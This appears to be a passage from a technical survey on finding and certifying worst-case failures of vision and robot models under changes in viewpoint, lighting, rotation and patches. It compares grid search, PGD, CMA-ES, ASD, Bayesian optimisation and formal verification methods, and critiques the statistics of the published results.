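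If there were 56 scenes, the evidence that grid search plus PGD is the stronger attack is suggestive at best. In the case most favourable to it, it broke five signs that grid search alone missed, and missed none that grid search alone broke. If the two attacks were equally likely to win on any sign where they disagree, all five disagreements would favour the same attack about 6% of the time. With four disagreements, this rises to 12.5%. Random search and random starts plus PGD also differ by about five signs, and that comparison used the same kind of network and the same signs.

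Larger collections now exist, such as the MAPS collection of Galella and colleagues, which has 2,618 objects from 560 classes. A difference of 8 percentage points would be about 209 of those objects. PGD is hard to run on MAPS because its renderer, Blender, supplies no gradients. An attacker could estimate them by finite differences, but with nine parameters each step takes 18 renderings. Taking six steps from every point of a grid with three values per parameter would require over two million renderings per object. Galella and colleagues suggest differentiable rendering as a future way to search for failures.

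### Networks trained to resist the attack

Venkatesh and colleagues also used the attacks that required less computation, at about 225 evaluations each, for adversarial training. They then tested the resulting networks with grid search followed by PGD.

| Training | Accuracy under grid plus PGD |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.27 |
| TRADES | 0.28 |
| Local linearization | 0.30 |
| Data augmentation | 0.45 |
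| Random search | 0.73 |
| Random starts plus PGD | 0.80 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.89 |
| Evolutionary search with PGD | 0.89 |

TRADES and local linearization, which were developed to defend against pixel changes, barely helped here. Data augmentation continually trained the network on new random scenes. Training with random search used the worst of 225 random scenes near each training scene, and its accuracy was 28 points higher than with data augmentation. That is about 16 of the 56 signs, too many to attribute to chance. The order of the better methods is less certain, because the difference between 0.73 and 0.80 is about four signs and the difference between 0.80 and 0.89 is about five.

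An attack's strength against the undefended network did not reliably predict how useful it was for training. Evolutionary search without gradients was a slightly weaker attack than random starts plus PGD, leaving accuracy at 0.53 instead of 0.51. But training with evolutionary search gave an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for training with random starts plus PGD. Yang and colleagues found a similar mismatch for rotations, where PGD was poor for testing networks but useful for training them.

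The adversarially trained networks scored 0.93 on unaltered scenes and 0.89 under grid plus PGD, so the attack broke only about two more signs. Like any accuracy under attack, 0.89 is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Training can reshape the loss so that an attack with three starting values per parameter no longer finds the remaining errors, and Venkatesh and colleagues report no second attack on these networks. In their 17-parameter version, changing the attack lowered the best network's score from 0.73 to 0.63. They could have used the four-value grid as a second test of the seven-parameter networks. On 56 scenes, it needs about 918,000 renderings per network, fewer than half as many as one pass of adversarial training.

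The test signs also came from the same 56 models the networks had trained on. Alcorn and colleagues trained an AlexNet classifier on poses that had fooled it, and its typical error on random poses of the training objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven objects it had not trained on, the error was still 89.2%. The 0.89 may likewise apply only to these 56 models, and not to a bent, faded or differently made sign of the same type.

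## Searching when a grid is too large

Venkatesh and colleagues also ran the traffic-sign experiment with 17 parameters, adding the colours of the light and the shininess of the sign. For each test scene, a grid then has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 points with two values per parameter, or 3¹⁷ (about 129 million) with three. Nugent and Deng built fast scene generators for testing vision models. One has 13 parameters and renders about 870 scenes per second. At that speed, the three-value grid would take 41 hours for one test scene. Their largest generator has 69 parameters and renders 350 scenes per second, so even a grid with two values for each of its parameters would take over 50 billion years.

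A grid would waste most of those evaluations because all its points are fixed in advance. An attacker can instead use the losses measured so far to choose the next point to evaluate.

### How CMA-ES works

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) is a standard search of this kind, and it needs no gradients. It draws candidates from a normal distribution, which forms a cloud of points in parameter space, and then moves and reshapes the cloud according to which candidates did best. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out the steps of each round, or "generation". For an attacker who wants a high loss, they are:

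1. Draw a small number of candidates from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C. The mean is the centre of the cloud, σ sets its overall size, and the matrix C sets its shape.
2. Run the model on each candidate and rank the candidates by loss.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the best half, with more weight on the better ranks.
4. Adjust C so that the cloud stretches in the directions that led to the best candidates.
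5. Increase σ if recent moves of the mean point the same way, and reduce it if they cancel out.

The main part of the update in step 4 is

C ← (1 − c) · C + c · Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ,

where yᵢ is the step from the old mean to the i-th best candidate, divided by σ, wᵢ is its weight, and c is a small learning rate.

Suppose the attacker controls a camera angle and a light angle, and the mean is at (0, 0) degrees. The three best candidates are (6, 4), (3, 5) and (5, 1), with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The new mean is (4.9, 3.7). The weighted average of the squared steps from the old mean is 25.7 for the camera and 15.7 for the light, and the weighted average of their products is 17.5. The correlation is therefore 0.87, so the update stretches the cloud of candidates along the diagonal where both angles increase together.

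If the steps were measured from the new mean instead of the old one, the average squares would be only 1.7 and 2.0, and the cloud would shrink when it should be moving. Hansen points out that the cross-entropy method, a related search, measures from the new mean, and warns that this kind of update can make a search settle too early when few candidates survive each round.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the losses, so a jump from 0.5 to 2.0 affects the update exactly as a rise from 0.5 to 0.51 would, and discontinuities cause no special problems. Plateaus still cause problems because, if every candidate has the same loss, the ranking is arbitrary and the cloud of candidates drifts at random until one has a different loss. The search can also end on a low peak. Hansen notes that using more candidates per generation helps to avoid this but usually slows the search.

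### Adding gradient steps

Venkatesh and colleagues combined CMA-ES with PGD in a method called alternating evolutionary sampling and descent (ASD). Each generation has five steps:

1. Sample several parameter settings from the normal distribution.
2. Climb from each one with a few steps of PGD, changing only the parameters that have a usable gradient.
3. Score each setting by the loss at the end of its climb, and discard all but the best few.
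4. Update the mean and covariance of the distribution from the survivors' new positions.
5. Record the best setting found so far, which becomes the result after the last generation.

CMA-ES gives a low rank to a candidate near the foot of a high peak, but ASD may rank it first because ASD scores candidates only after PGD has climbed from them. ASD's distribution therefore moves towards points from which PGD reaches a high loss. On a plateau PGD makes no progress, so ASD behaves like CMA-ES but uses more compute.

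The formulas Venkatesh and colleagues published differ from Hansen's in two ways. They weight the survivors by loss instead of rank, so one very high loss can dominate an update. The formula for the mean also uses the raw losses as weights, without scaling them to add up to one, so the mean moves further when the losses are high. That may be a misprint, since Venkatesh and colleagues write that they scale the weights this way before each update. They describe their outline as simplified and refer readers to Hansen for the full algorithm.

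### Results with 17 parameters

The table shows the accuracy of the network with standard training under four attacks. The numbers of backward passes are calculated from the settings.

| Attack | Candidates per generation | PGD steps from each | Generations | Function evaluations | Backward passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 225 | 0 | 1 | 225 | 0 | 0.38 |
| CMA-ES | 9 | 0 | 25 | 225 | 0 | 0.32 |
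| Random starts plus PGD | 45 | 4 | 1 | 225 | 180 | 0.23 |
| ASD | 7 | 3 | 8 | 224 | 168 | 0.20 |

If the test set had 56 scenes, the network still recognised 21 signs under random search, 18 under CMA-ES, 13 under random search with PGD, and 11 under ASD, which replaces the random starts with a moving distribution. Adding PGD to random search therefore reduced the count by eight. The further drop of two under ASD is too small to show which of those last two attacks is stronger, though the comparison is fair because they used almost the same number of forward and backward passes. CMA-ES used no backward passes, so it should have had roughly 400 evaluations for equal computation.

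CMA-ES also had too few generations to learn the shape of its cloud. With 17 parameters, C has 153 separate entries, compared with 28 for seven parameters. By Hansen's rule of thumb, learning them with nine candidates per generation takes about 17 generations for seven parameters and about 100 for 17. The run had only 25, so its weak result is little evidence of how CMA-ES would perform with a larger budget.

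Random search worked much better with 17 parameters than with seven, where it left an accuracy of 0.60. With 17 parameters, 225 random guesses did almost as much damage as the 16,384-point grid did with seven, which left an accuracy of 0.35. A space too large to cover can still be easy to attack if a large enough share of it is harmful, and the ten extra parameters seem to have enlarged that share. The difficulty of covering the space matters more for networks that have few errors left.

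### A stronger test changes the comparison

Venkatesh and colleagues trained networks against each of the cheap attacks, then tested them with two attacks that each had 50,000 evaluations.

| Training | Accuracy under random starts plus PGD | Accuracy under ASD |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Local linearization | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Data augmentation | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Random search | 0.52 | 0.31 |
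| CMA-ES | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Random starts plus PGD | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| ASD | 0.73 | 0.63 |

All seven networks were less accurate under ASD than under random starts plus PGD. The network trained with CMA-ES had the largest drop, from 0.64 to 0.38, or about 15 of the 56 signs. It would have seemed almost as robust as the two best networks if tested only with random starts plus PGD. Data augmentation scored 10 points higher than TRADES on that test but one point lower under ASD. The networks trained on PGD and on ASD both scored 0.73 with random starts plus PGD, but 0.55 and 0.63 respectively under ASD.

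ASD's advantage was 3 points on the undefended network with about 225 evaluations, but between 4 and 26 points here, with a larger budget. One likely reason is that each generation of ASD builds on what earlier ones found, while random restarts are independent, however many there are. The networks also differ, so the larger budget may not explain all of the increase.

Testing with ASD could favour the network trained on ASD, because a search may miss the errors that remain after training against it. The network trained on PGD could have had a similar advantage in the tie at 0.73. On the network trained on ASD, ASD still found about six more errors than random starts plus PGD, so the training did not make it miss every remaining error. But both 0.55 and 0.63 are upper limits, so the true worst cases could be in the opposite order. The 8-point gap between them is also only four or five signs.

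Testing both networks with a third attack that neither had trained on would have been a fairer comparison. CMA-ES was available, and 50,000 evaluations would have been enough for more than 5,000 generations of nine candidates each.

### Swapping training and test attacks

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, tested networks against two attacks that choose the position and rotation of a camera around an object, using six parameters. The older attack, ViewFool, searches with one normal distribution. Their own attack, GMVFool, which they also used for training, searches with a mixture of several, so it can find several peaks at once.

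Both attacks use a renderer that supplies gradients, but computing them for a full image takes a lot of memory, so the attacks estimate the slope from losses at random camera positions, as in the averaging method for discontinuous losses. They maximise the average loss over a distribution of camera positions, plus a term that keeps the distribution spread out. They can therefore miss a harmful view that is surrounded by harmless ones.

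The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, an image classifier, after different kinds of training.

| Training views | Accuracy under ViewFool | Accuracy under GMVFool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28% | 8.98% |
| Random | 34.80% | 33.52% |
| From ViewFool | 55.12% | 58.75% |
| From GMVFool | 59.84% | 59.61% |

The network trained with GMVFool did better than the one trained with ViewFool, even under ViewFool attacks. This is stronger evidence for GMVFool training than there is for ASD training, since the ASD-trained network only tied with its rival under the rival's attack. The ViewFool-trained network was more accurate under GMVFool than under ViewFool, so the table does not support Ruan and colleagues' argument that training with ViewFool overfits to ViewFool.

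The mixture was not a stronger attack on the undefended network. One harmful peak is enough to cause an error, so finding several helps mainly with training. The two attacks are also similar, so if one tends to miss a kind of error, the other may miss it too.

Nugent and Deng (November 2026) trained networks to estimate the slope of a surface, find chairs and locate human joints in rendered scenes with 13 to 69 parameters. Their training method, Simple-PAT, uses many small CMA-ES searches to find hard scenes. They then attacked every network with six searches, including CMA-ES, a genetic algorithm, uniform random sampling and DIRECT-L, which divides the space into boxes. None of the searches used gradients, and each ran for one million evaluations per network. They also tried the worst scenes found for each network on all the others. With 25 networks per task, this pooled the results of 150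 million evaluations for each task.

This design gives each search an equal budget and reduces the advantage of training on the test attack. On the 13-parameter chair task, the worst error of networks trained with Simple-PAT rose steeply under the two strongest attacks, the genetic algorithm and TuRBO, which fits statistical models of the loss in small regions. Nugent and Deng call the defence "broken" by these attacks. Even so, its worst loss averaged 2.16, compared with 3.21 for the next best training method and 4.78 for training on random scenes.

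Nugent and Deng also trained five networks with each method, and the results varied widely between runs. On the surface task, four of the five Simple-PAT networks had worst errors between 19.1 and 28.3 degrees, and the fifth had a worst error of 44.3 degrees. In a repeat with 15 networks, two exceeded 40 degrees. When they showed those two networks' worst scenes to other Simple-PAT networks, the average error was only 15.7 degrees. A ranking based on one trained network per method could easily reverse in a second run, including the ranking of the networks trained on PGD and ASD, which differed by four or five signs.

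Even after 150 million evaluations, Nugent and Deng could not tell whether their search was complete, because they could not assume any limit on how fast the error changes. They therefore report only the worst case their procedure found.

### Patches: gradients for the content but not the location

The loss has a gradient with respect to an adversarial patch's colours but not its location. Venkatesh and colleagues pasted 4-by-4-pixel patches onto CIFAR-10 images and gave each attack about 50 evaluations.

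For this task, ASD samples seven locations per generation. It runs ten steps of PGD on the patch's colours at one of them, then moves the finished patch to the other six and measures the loss at each. It uses the seven losses to update the distribution over locations. This takes much less computation than designing a new patch for each location, but it assumes that a patch optimised at one location gives a fair idea of how good the other locations are.

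| Attack | How it chooses the location | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | Searches colours and location together | 0.52 |
| Location-optimised attack | Compares neighbouring positions and moves to a better one | 0.38 |
| Random starts plus PGD | Tries five random locations | 0.28 |
| ASD | Samples from a distribution that it updates | 0.22 |

The location-optimised attack, an earlier method, alternates between changing the patch's colours and changing its location. It did worse than trying five locations and keeping the patch fixed at each. According to Venkatesh and colleagues, its developers had found the same thing at equal budgets. A likely reason is that the patch stays near a poor starting location.

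ASD's lead over random starts plus PGD is more convincing here than for the traffic signs, because the test set had 1,000 pictures and a difference of 6 points is about 60 of them. ASD also needed only 30 backward passes, compared with 50. The CMA-ES result is less informative. CMA-ES had 18 numbers to search, by Venkatesh and colleagues' count, and ran for only six generations of eight candidates, which was too few to learn much about the shape of the loss.

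They then trained networks against larger patches of 8 by 8 pixels, using 25 evaluations per attack, and tested them with a version of ASD that uses about 1,470 evaluations. Accuracy was 0.05 after training with CMA-ES, 0.30 with the location-optimised attack, 0.56 with random starts plus PGD, and 0.60 with ASD. They again used ASD for both training and testing, but this time they reported no second test.

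A grid could have settled the matter, because an 8-by-8 patch fits into a 32-by-32 picture in only 25 × 25 = 625 positions. Running 100 steps of PGD at every position would take about 63,000 evaluations per picture, not far above the 50,000 spent on each traffic-sign scene. When only a few parameters lack a useful gradient, an attacker can search those on a grid and optimise the rest with PGD, even if a grid over all the parameters would be too large. PGD may still stop at a poor set of colours.

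### Robots and driving simulators

Many simulators have no usable gradient, so PGD is not an option. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used CMA-ES to attack models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. It searched over three rotation angles of an object, four settings of a light, or the two coordinates of a picture placed on the table.

Their objective measures how far the robot's actions differ from its normal ones and adds a large bonus if the task fails, which makes the objective discontinuous. The bonus is needed because a robot can move differently and still succeed. A gradient would not reflect the bonus, but CMA-ES ranks every failed task above every completed one.

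The OpenVLA model's average failure rate was 23.5% with no changes, 56.0% with random rotations and 83.0% with the rotations that the search found. The 27-point gap between random and searched rotations measures the benefit of CMA-ES only if random sampling had the same number of trials and kept its worst result. If each task had a single random rotation, part of the gap would come from trying more rotations. That effect can be large. In Engstrom and colleagues' image experiments, ten random guesses were far stronger than one.

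In driving tests, each evaluation may be a whole simulated journey, so the tester can run only tens or hundreds. Bayesian optimisation suits this limit because it uses extra computation to choose each trial. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes the usual loop. The tester runs a few initial scenarios and fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the results. The model gives an estimate of how dangerous each untested scenario is and how uncertain that estimate is. The tester then chooses the next scenario using a formula that combines the two, favouring scenarios that look dangerous or are poorly understood. After each run, the tester refits the model.

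*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) applies this loop in CARLA, a driving simulator. The search varied only one parameter, a pedestrian's timing, between 6 and 18 seconds, and used 60 runs for each simulated pedestrian, 15 of them random. According to the paper, a grid would also have worked. Sixty evenly spaced values would have been about 0.2 seconds apart. The paper used Bayesian optimisation because it extends to more parameters.

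Bayesian optimisation assumes that nearby scenarios have similar outcomes. A crash that occurs only in a narrow range of timings breaks that assumption. If none of the early runs falls in the range, the fitted model may predict safety there with unjustified confidence. A grid has a known spacing, so the tester at least knows how wide a missed range could be.

Other driving tests divide the search into parts. *Dynasto* (2026) first uses reinforcement learning to find hostile behaviour for another car, then uses a genetic algorithm to search the starting conditions, such as both vehicles' lanes, headings and speeds. Lanes take whole-number values, so the outcome can jump when the search moves from one lane to the next. *D4+* (2025) searches for hostile manoeuvres in CARLA with Bayesian optimisation and the cross-entropy method.

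Some methods search for a different kind of worst case. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes adaptive stress testing, which looks for failures that are also likely to happen in traffic. Finding none is evidence against likely failures, but a rare and disastrous combination may still exist inside the allowed range.

Such searches also break current models. Nugent and Deng ran CMA-ES against SAM 3, a general model for outlining objects, which had to find chairs in their scenes. On both chair tasks, SAM 3's worst error was more than 270 times its median error. For SAM 3D Body, which estimates human poses, they found a scene with a joint error of over a metre within 100,000 evaluations.

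### A hybrid attack with doubtful results

Benchaira and Cherif (2026), in *SA-FGSM*, report the largest advantage for a hybrid of global and local search. They attacked networks from the RobustBench ranking by changing pixels, with a budget of 8/255. Their attack starts with simulated annealing, a random search that accepts every improvement and sometimes accepts worse points, but less often over time, and then takes one full-sized FGSM step. Across four combinations of dataset and network, it succeeded on an average of 83.6% of images, compared with 51.9% for a group of gradient attacks.

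The budgets were unequal, though not always in the hybrid's favour. The 51.9% includes single-step FGSM, and every PGD run started from the unaltered picture, with no random restarts. Benchaira and Cherif also tuned each version of their attack with 200 trials, while PGD had standard settings. But extra computation cannot explain the gap on the larger CIFAR-10 network, where the fastest version of their attack took 59 milliseconds per picture and succeeded on 85.8%, while PGD with 100 steps took 1,230 milliseconds and succeeded on 35.1%.

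There are two reasons to doubt these results. The version with 20 search steps beat the version with 81 on all four combinations, although a longer search for harmful pictures should normally help. The published algorithm also appears to search in the wrong direction. It defines a picture's "energy" as minus the cross-entropy loss and keeps the picture with the highest energy, which is the one with the lowest loss. One FGSM step from that picture would have to produce nearly all the successes, yet FGSM alone succeeded on only 30.9% of pictures on that network. The code may differ from the published algorithm, and rerunning the networks on the saved attack pictures would show whether the successes are real.

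## What a grid search can guarantee

A grid search, like any other search, gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, because the true maximum may lie between grid points. An evaluator who knows one more fact about the loss can also use the grid's spacing to set an upper bound.

### How far the loss can rise between grid points

The missing fact is a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast the loss can change. For any two parameter settings p and q, the losses must satisfy

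|L(p) − L(q)| ≤ K · maxᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where the right-hand side uses the largest difference in any single parameter. Suppose neighbouring grid values are h apart and the outermost ones are at most h/2 from the edge of the range. Every setting then has a grid point within h/2 of it in every parameter, so

highest loss on the grid ≤ true maximum ≤ highest loss on the grid + K·h/2.

A proof of safety needs a loss that shows whether the model errs, so the evaluator should use the highest score of any wrong label minus the correct label's score. This difference is negative when the model is right. Suppose a grid over angles has a spacing of 2 degrees, its highest loss is −0.3, and K is 0.2 per degree. The true maximum is then at most −0.3 + 0.2 × 2/2 = −0.1, so no angle in the range causes an error. If K is 0.5, the limit is +0.2, and the grid does not rule out an error. The evaluator would then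 need a spacing below 1.2 degrees, or smaller still if the finer grid contains a higher loss.

With several parameters, it helps to rescale each range to run from 0 to 1 and divide it into m equal parts, with a grid value in the middle of each. The spacing is 1/m, so the true maximum is at most K/(2m) above the highest grid loss. To reduce that margin to ε, the evaluator needs m = K/(2ε) values per parameter. With n parameters, the grid has

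(K / 2ε)ⁿ points.

If K is 20 and ε is 0.5, the grid has 20 points for one parameter, 8,000 for three and 1.28 billion for the seven parameters of the traffic-sign scenes.

Choosing the points more cleverly does not remove this growth in the worst case. If a search evaluates fewer than mⁿ points, at least one of the mⁿ cells has no point inside it. The loss could be zero everywhere except in that cell, where it rises to a peak of K/(2m). Every evaluation would return zero, as if there were no peak.

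A grid search loses this guarantee if the loss can jump. If the loss jumps by J, the losses at two settings on either side of the jump differ by J however close the settings are. K would have to be at least J divided by the distance between them, which grows without limit as they get closer. When K is finite, a peak that rises J above its surroundings must be at least 2J/K wide, so a fine enough grid will land on it. A jump removes that minimum width, so a thin harmful strip can fit between the points of any grid.

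The predicted label always changes abruptly, even when the loss is continuous. An evaluator who records only right or wrong at each point, as in the 775-point rotation grid, therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant K to use and needs to record the loss at each point too.

### Where a Lipschitz constant could come from

*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) studies searches that return their best point and an "error certificate", a proven limit on how far the loss at that point is below the maximum. These searches need a valid K, and the smallest one is rarely known in practice, according to the paper. A larger K is also valid, but doubling K multiplies the number of grid points by 2ⁿ, or 128 for seven parameters.

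A proof by Wang and colleagues gives part of the answer for rotations, shifts and scaling. With bilinear interpolation, moving the lookup point sideways changes the new pixel's value at a rate equal to a weighted average of two differences between neighbouring pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neither difference can exceed 1, so the rate is at most 1 per pixel of movement. The same limit holds for vertical movement. Because the picture has a limited size, the lookup point moves at a limited rate as the angle, shift or scale changes. Multiplying the two limits gives a finite K for each pixel.

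The Lipschitz constant K can be large. In a picture 224 pixels wide, turning by one degree moves the lookup point for a corner by about 1.95 pixels both horizontally and vertically, so the corner's value could change at a rate of up to 3.9 per degree. With a spacing of 2 degrees, the bound K·h/2 is also 3.9, which is more than the value can ever change, since that change is at most 1. Real photographs are smoother, but the evaluator also needs a Lipschitz constant for the network. Wang and colleagues note that computing the smallest such constant exactly is NP-hard.

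### DIRECT and GeoRobust

DIRECT, a 1993 algorithm by Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman, searches a space without knowing K. Wang and colleagues adapted it to images in a program called GeoRobust, which works as follows:

1. Rescale the parameter space to a cube with sides of length 1 and evaluate the loss at its centre.
2. Along each of the longest sides, evaluate the two points a third of a side away from the centre.
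3. Cut the box into thirds along those sides, so that each evaluated point is the centre of its own smaller box. The best new points get the largest boxes.
4. Select the promising boxes and repeat steps 2 and 3 on them.

An optimistic guess for the highest loss in a box is the loss at its centre plus K times half its longest side. Since K is unknown, DIRECT selects any box that has the highest guess for some positive K, unless the possible improvement is negligible. Suppose half the longest side is 1/6 for box A and 1/18 for boxes B and C, and the losses at their centres are 0.2 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.5 for C. C's guess is always lower than B's. A has the highest guess when K is above 6.3, and B has the highest when K is lower, so DIRECT divides both A and B.

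This rule combines local and global search. Increasing K shifts the selection from boxes with high losses towards big boxes that the search has hardly explored. GeoRobust also selects some runner-up boxes of each size, because a graphics processor can evaluate a batch of pictures in little more time than one.

One of the largest remaining boxes always qualifies, so the search eventually divides every box. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that, after T rounds with n parameters, the best loss found is less than

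K / (T + 1)^(1/n)

below the true maximum, if the loss has a finite K. Getting within ε can therefore take up to about (K/ε)ⁿ rounds, which grows with the number of parameters just as a grid does. In their ImageNet tests, rotation, two shifts and scaling made four parameters, and GeoRobust had at most 150 rounds. The proven gap is then about K/3.5. If K were 20, the true maximum could be 5.7 above the best loss found, so the theorem says almost nothing useful at that budget.

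In practice, GeoRobust did much better than the theorem guarantees. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with 74% accuracy on unaltered pictures, allowing rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling by up to 10%. With all three combined, GeoRobust and the grid search both lowered the model's accuracy to 46%, but GeoRobust used about 1,300 evaluations per picture and the grid search used 100,000.

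With shifts alone, GeoRobust left 57% of pictures classified correctly, and a grid of 5,000 points left 59%. With rotation and shifts, GeoRobust left 46% and the grid left 49%. These percentages appear to be based on errors that the searches found. If so, the grid missed harmful shifts for at least 2% of the pictures, even though neighbouring shifts were about 0.6 pixels apart if the 5,000 points were evenly spaced. The grid may have missed them because bilinear interpolation blurs a picture differently at different fractions of a pixel, so harmful shifts may fall within a very small range.

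Whenever GeoRobust stops, it also estimates how bad the true worst case could be. It multiplies the steepest slope between points it has evaluated by the size of the box with the worst result so far, then adds the product to that result. Wang and colleagues count a picture as "verified" if the label would stay the same even in this estimated worst case.

The word "verified" is too strong. A slope between two tested points cannot exceed the smallest valid K and may be far below it. If all the tested points lie on a plateau, the estimated slope is zero and the estimated worst-case loss equals the plateau's loss, even if a harmful strip lies between them. The calculation also assumes that the true worst case is in the current best box.

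In simple tests with rotation alone or scaling alone, GeoRobust's verified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 matched that of a 2,000-point grid search. On 18 ImageNet classifiers with all the changes combined, verified accuracy was 1.6 to 22.9 percentage points below accuracy under attack. The gap consists of images for which GeoRobust found no error but its estimate could not exclude one.

### Listing every distinct image

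*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) avoids Lipschitz constants by using a transformation with a finite number of results. If software rounds every lookup point to the nearest pixel, a tiny change in the rotation angle usually leaves the picture unchanged. An evaluator can then test each distinct picture once.

Rotating an image moves each pixel along a circle around the centre. The pixel's rounded position changes only where the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns of pixels. Pei and colleagues' program, VeriVis, calculates the angles of these crossings for every pixel and sorts them. The image stays the same between consecutive angles, so one test per interval covers every possible angle. This works even if the model's loss has jumps, and it requires only the model's output.

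A picture 224 pixels wide has at most 95,496 distinct versions under rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, and one 299 pixels wide has at most 225,552. Checking all the versions of a picture at the smaller size took about 12 minutes on the VGG-19 classifier. Whole-pixel shifts of up to 10 pixels gave 400 versions, which took about 9 seconds to check.

Combining changes multiplies the number of versions. Rotating a picture by up to 2 degrees, rounding, and then shifting it would give about 38 million versions, which VGG-19 would take about 63 hours per picture to check. The method also depends on the rounding. With bilinear interpolation, pixel values change continuously with the angle, so there are infinitely many versions unless the software rounds those values too. If it rounds them to 256 levels and each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-pixel picture crosses 100 levels, a rotation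 alone could give about 15 million versions.

Pei and colleagues also compared VeriVis with projected gradient descent on brightness changes, and VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many harmful settings. The difference in the number of vulnerable pictures found could be much smaller, because the gradient method needs to find only one harmful setting to show that a picture is vulnerable. VeriVis checks every setting, so it can also show that a picture has no harmful ones. For brightness, this meant checking only about 200 settings and took 5 seconds, so there was little reason to use gradients.

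### Certifying every angle in a range

Rotating an image moves its pixel values along a curve, so certification methods enclose that curve in a flat-sided region that a verifier can handle. The verifier then tries to prove that every image in the region keeps the same label. DeepG, a 2019 method, builds the region from two straight lines per pixel, one below the pixel's value and one above it for every angle in an interval.

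To find the lower line, DeepG samples some angles and fits a line under the sampled values. The pixel's value could still dip below this line between samples, so the method uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the dip and lowers the line by that amount. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) do this in *Certified geometric robustness* with an evenly spaced grid and the same K·h/2 rule as before. Suppose the gap between value and line changes by at most 4 per degree, and the program divides a one-degree interval into 200 equal parts and checks the midpoint of each. If the value is never below the line at those points, it can dip below the line by at most 4 × (1/200)/2 = 0.01 anywhere in the interval. Lowering the line by 0.01 therefore makes it valid for every angle in the interval.

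The K in this calculation is the Lipschitz constant of the pixel's value, which the program can compute from the picture. The program doesn't need one for the network, because the verifier handles the network separately. However, the region also contains pictures that no rotation produces. If the network misclassifies one of those, the verifier cannot certify the original picture, even if the network is right on every real rotation.

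*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shrank the region by replacing one of the two lines for each pixel with a pair of line segments. On a small convolutional network and 50 MNIST digits, this raised the certified share from 20% to 48% in a 10-degree rotation test, and from 0% to 32% for shifts. In the rotation test, the verifier reached no answer for the other 52% of digits within the limit of 30 minutes per digit.

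They also report "falsified" digits, for which the verifier found a counterexample, but some of these were probably not real errors. In one shearing test, the verifier falsified 80% of the digits with single lines, yet certified 26% with two segments. These percentages add up to 106%, so if both runs used the same 50 digits, the verifier falsified at least three with single lines and then certified them with two segments. Those counterexamples were probably pictures in the larger region that no shear could produce.

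On CIFAR-10, for a small rotation combined with a shear, the certified share rose from 54.2% with DeepG to 66.0%. Batten and colleagues attribute much of the gain to VENUS, a stronger verifier that uses mixed integer programming. With VENUS and single lines, the share was already 65.0%.

Cohen and colleagues reduced the time by running the calculation on a graphics processor, which let them divide the range into more intervals. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way on 100 MNIST digits, Batten and colleagues had certified 91 digits at 28.3 seconds each, using 6-degree intervals. With 1-degree intervals, Cohen and colleagues certified 98 digits at 0.40 seconds each, while DeepG certified 98 at 211 seconds each.

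The network classified exactly 98 of the unaltered digits correctly, so its worst-case accuracy on this set is exactly 98%, and no attack that only rotates the digits within this range can lower it. In general, certification supplies the lower limit on worst-case accuracy that an attack cannot:

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Cohen and colleagues certified 65% accuracy under rotations of up to 10 degrees for a CIFAR-10 network with 74% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The network's accuracy under the worst rotation in that range is therefore between 65% and 74%, and a grid search could lower the upper bound.

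Adding parameters still greatly increases the computation. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, Cohen and colleagues divided the space into 100 squares, each 0.2 pixels wide, and certified 98 of 100 digits at 1.34 seconds per digit. Engstrom and colleagues used a larger range on MNIST, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Covering that range at the same resolution would take 54,000 boxes, or about 12 minutes per digit at the same speed per box, and boxes with three parameters are probably harder to certify.

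| Method | What it needs | What it costs | What it proves if it finds no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grid | Ability to run the model | mⁿ evaluations for m values of n parameters | The tested points are safe |
| Grid with a Lipschitz constant | A valid K for the loss, so no jumps | About (K/2ε)ⁿ evaluations | The true maximum is at most ε above the highest grid loss |
| GeoRobust, by Wang and colleagues | Ability to run the model; a finite K, which it estimates | About 670 to 1,300 evaluations per picture on ResNet-50 | The tested points are safe; its limit for the rest is an estimate |
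| Listing every image, by Pei and colleagues | Rounding to whole pixels and few parameters | Up to 95,496 evaluations for 2 degrees either way at 224 pixels | Every allowed setting is safe |
| Pixel bounds with a verifier, by Batten and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues | The network's weights and a valid K for each pixel | From under a second to 30 minutes per picture | Every allowed setting is safe, if the verifier succeeds |

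### Moving cameras and separate objects

Certification has begun to cover simple 3D changes. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended Batten and colleagues' method to a moving camera viewing a flat surface, such as a road sign. A formula called a homography gives each point's position in the new view. It divides by the point's depth, so the position jumps at the angle where the depth reaches zero. For sideways turns of the camera, that angle was between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside the range they tested. They also assume that nothing blocks the view of the surface, which excludes the jumps caused by one object hiding another.

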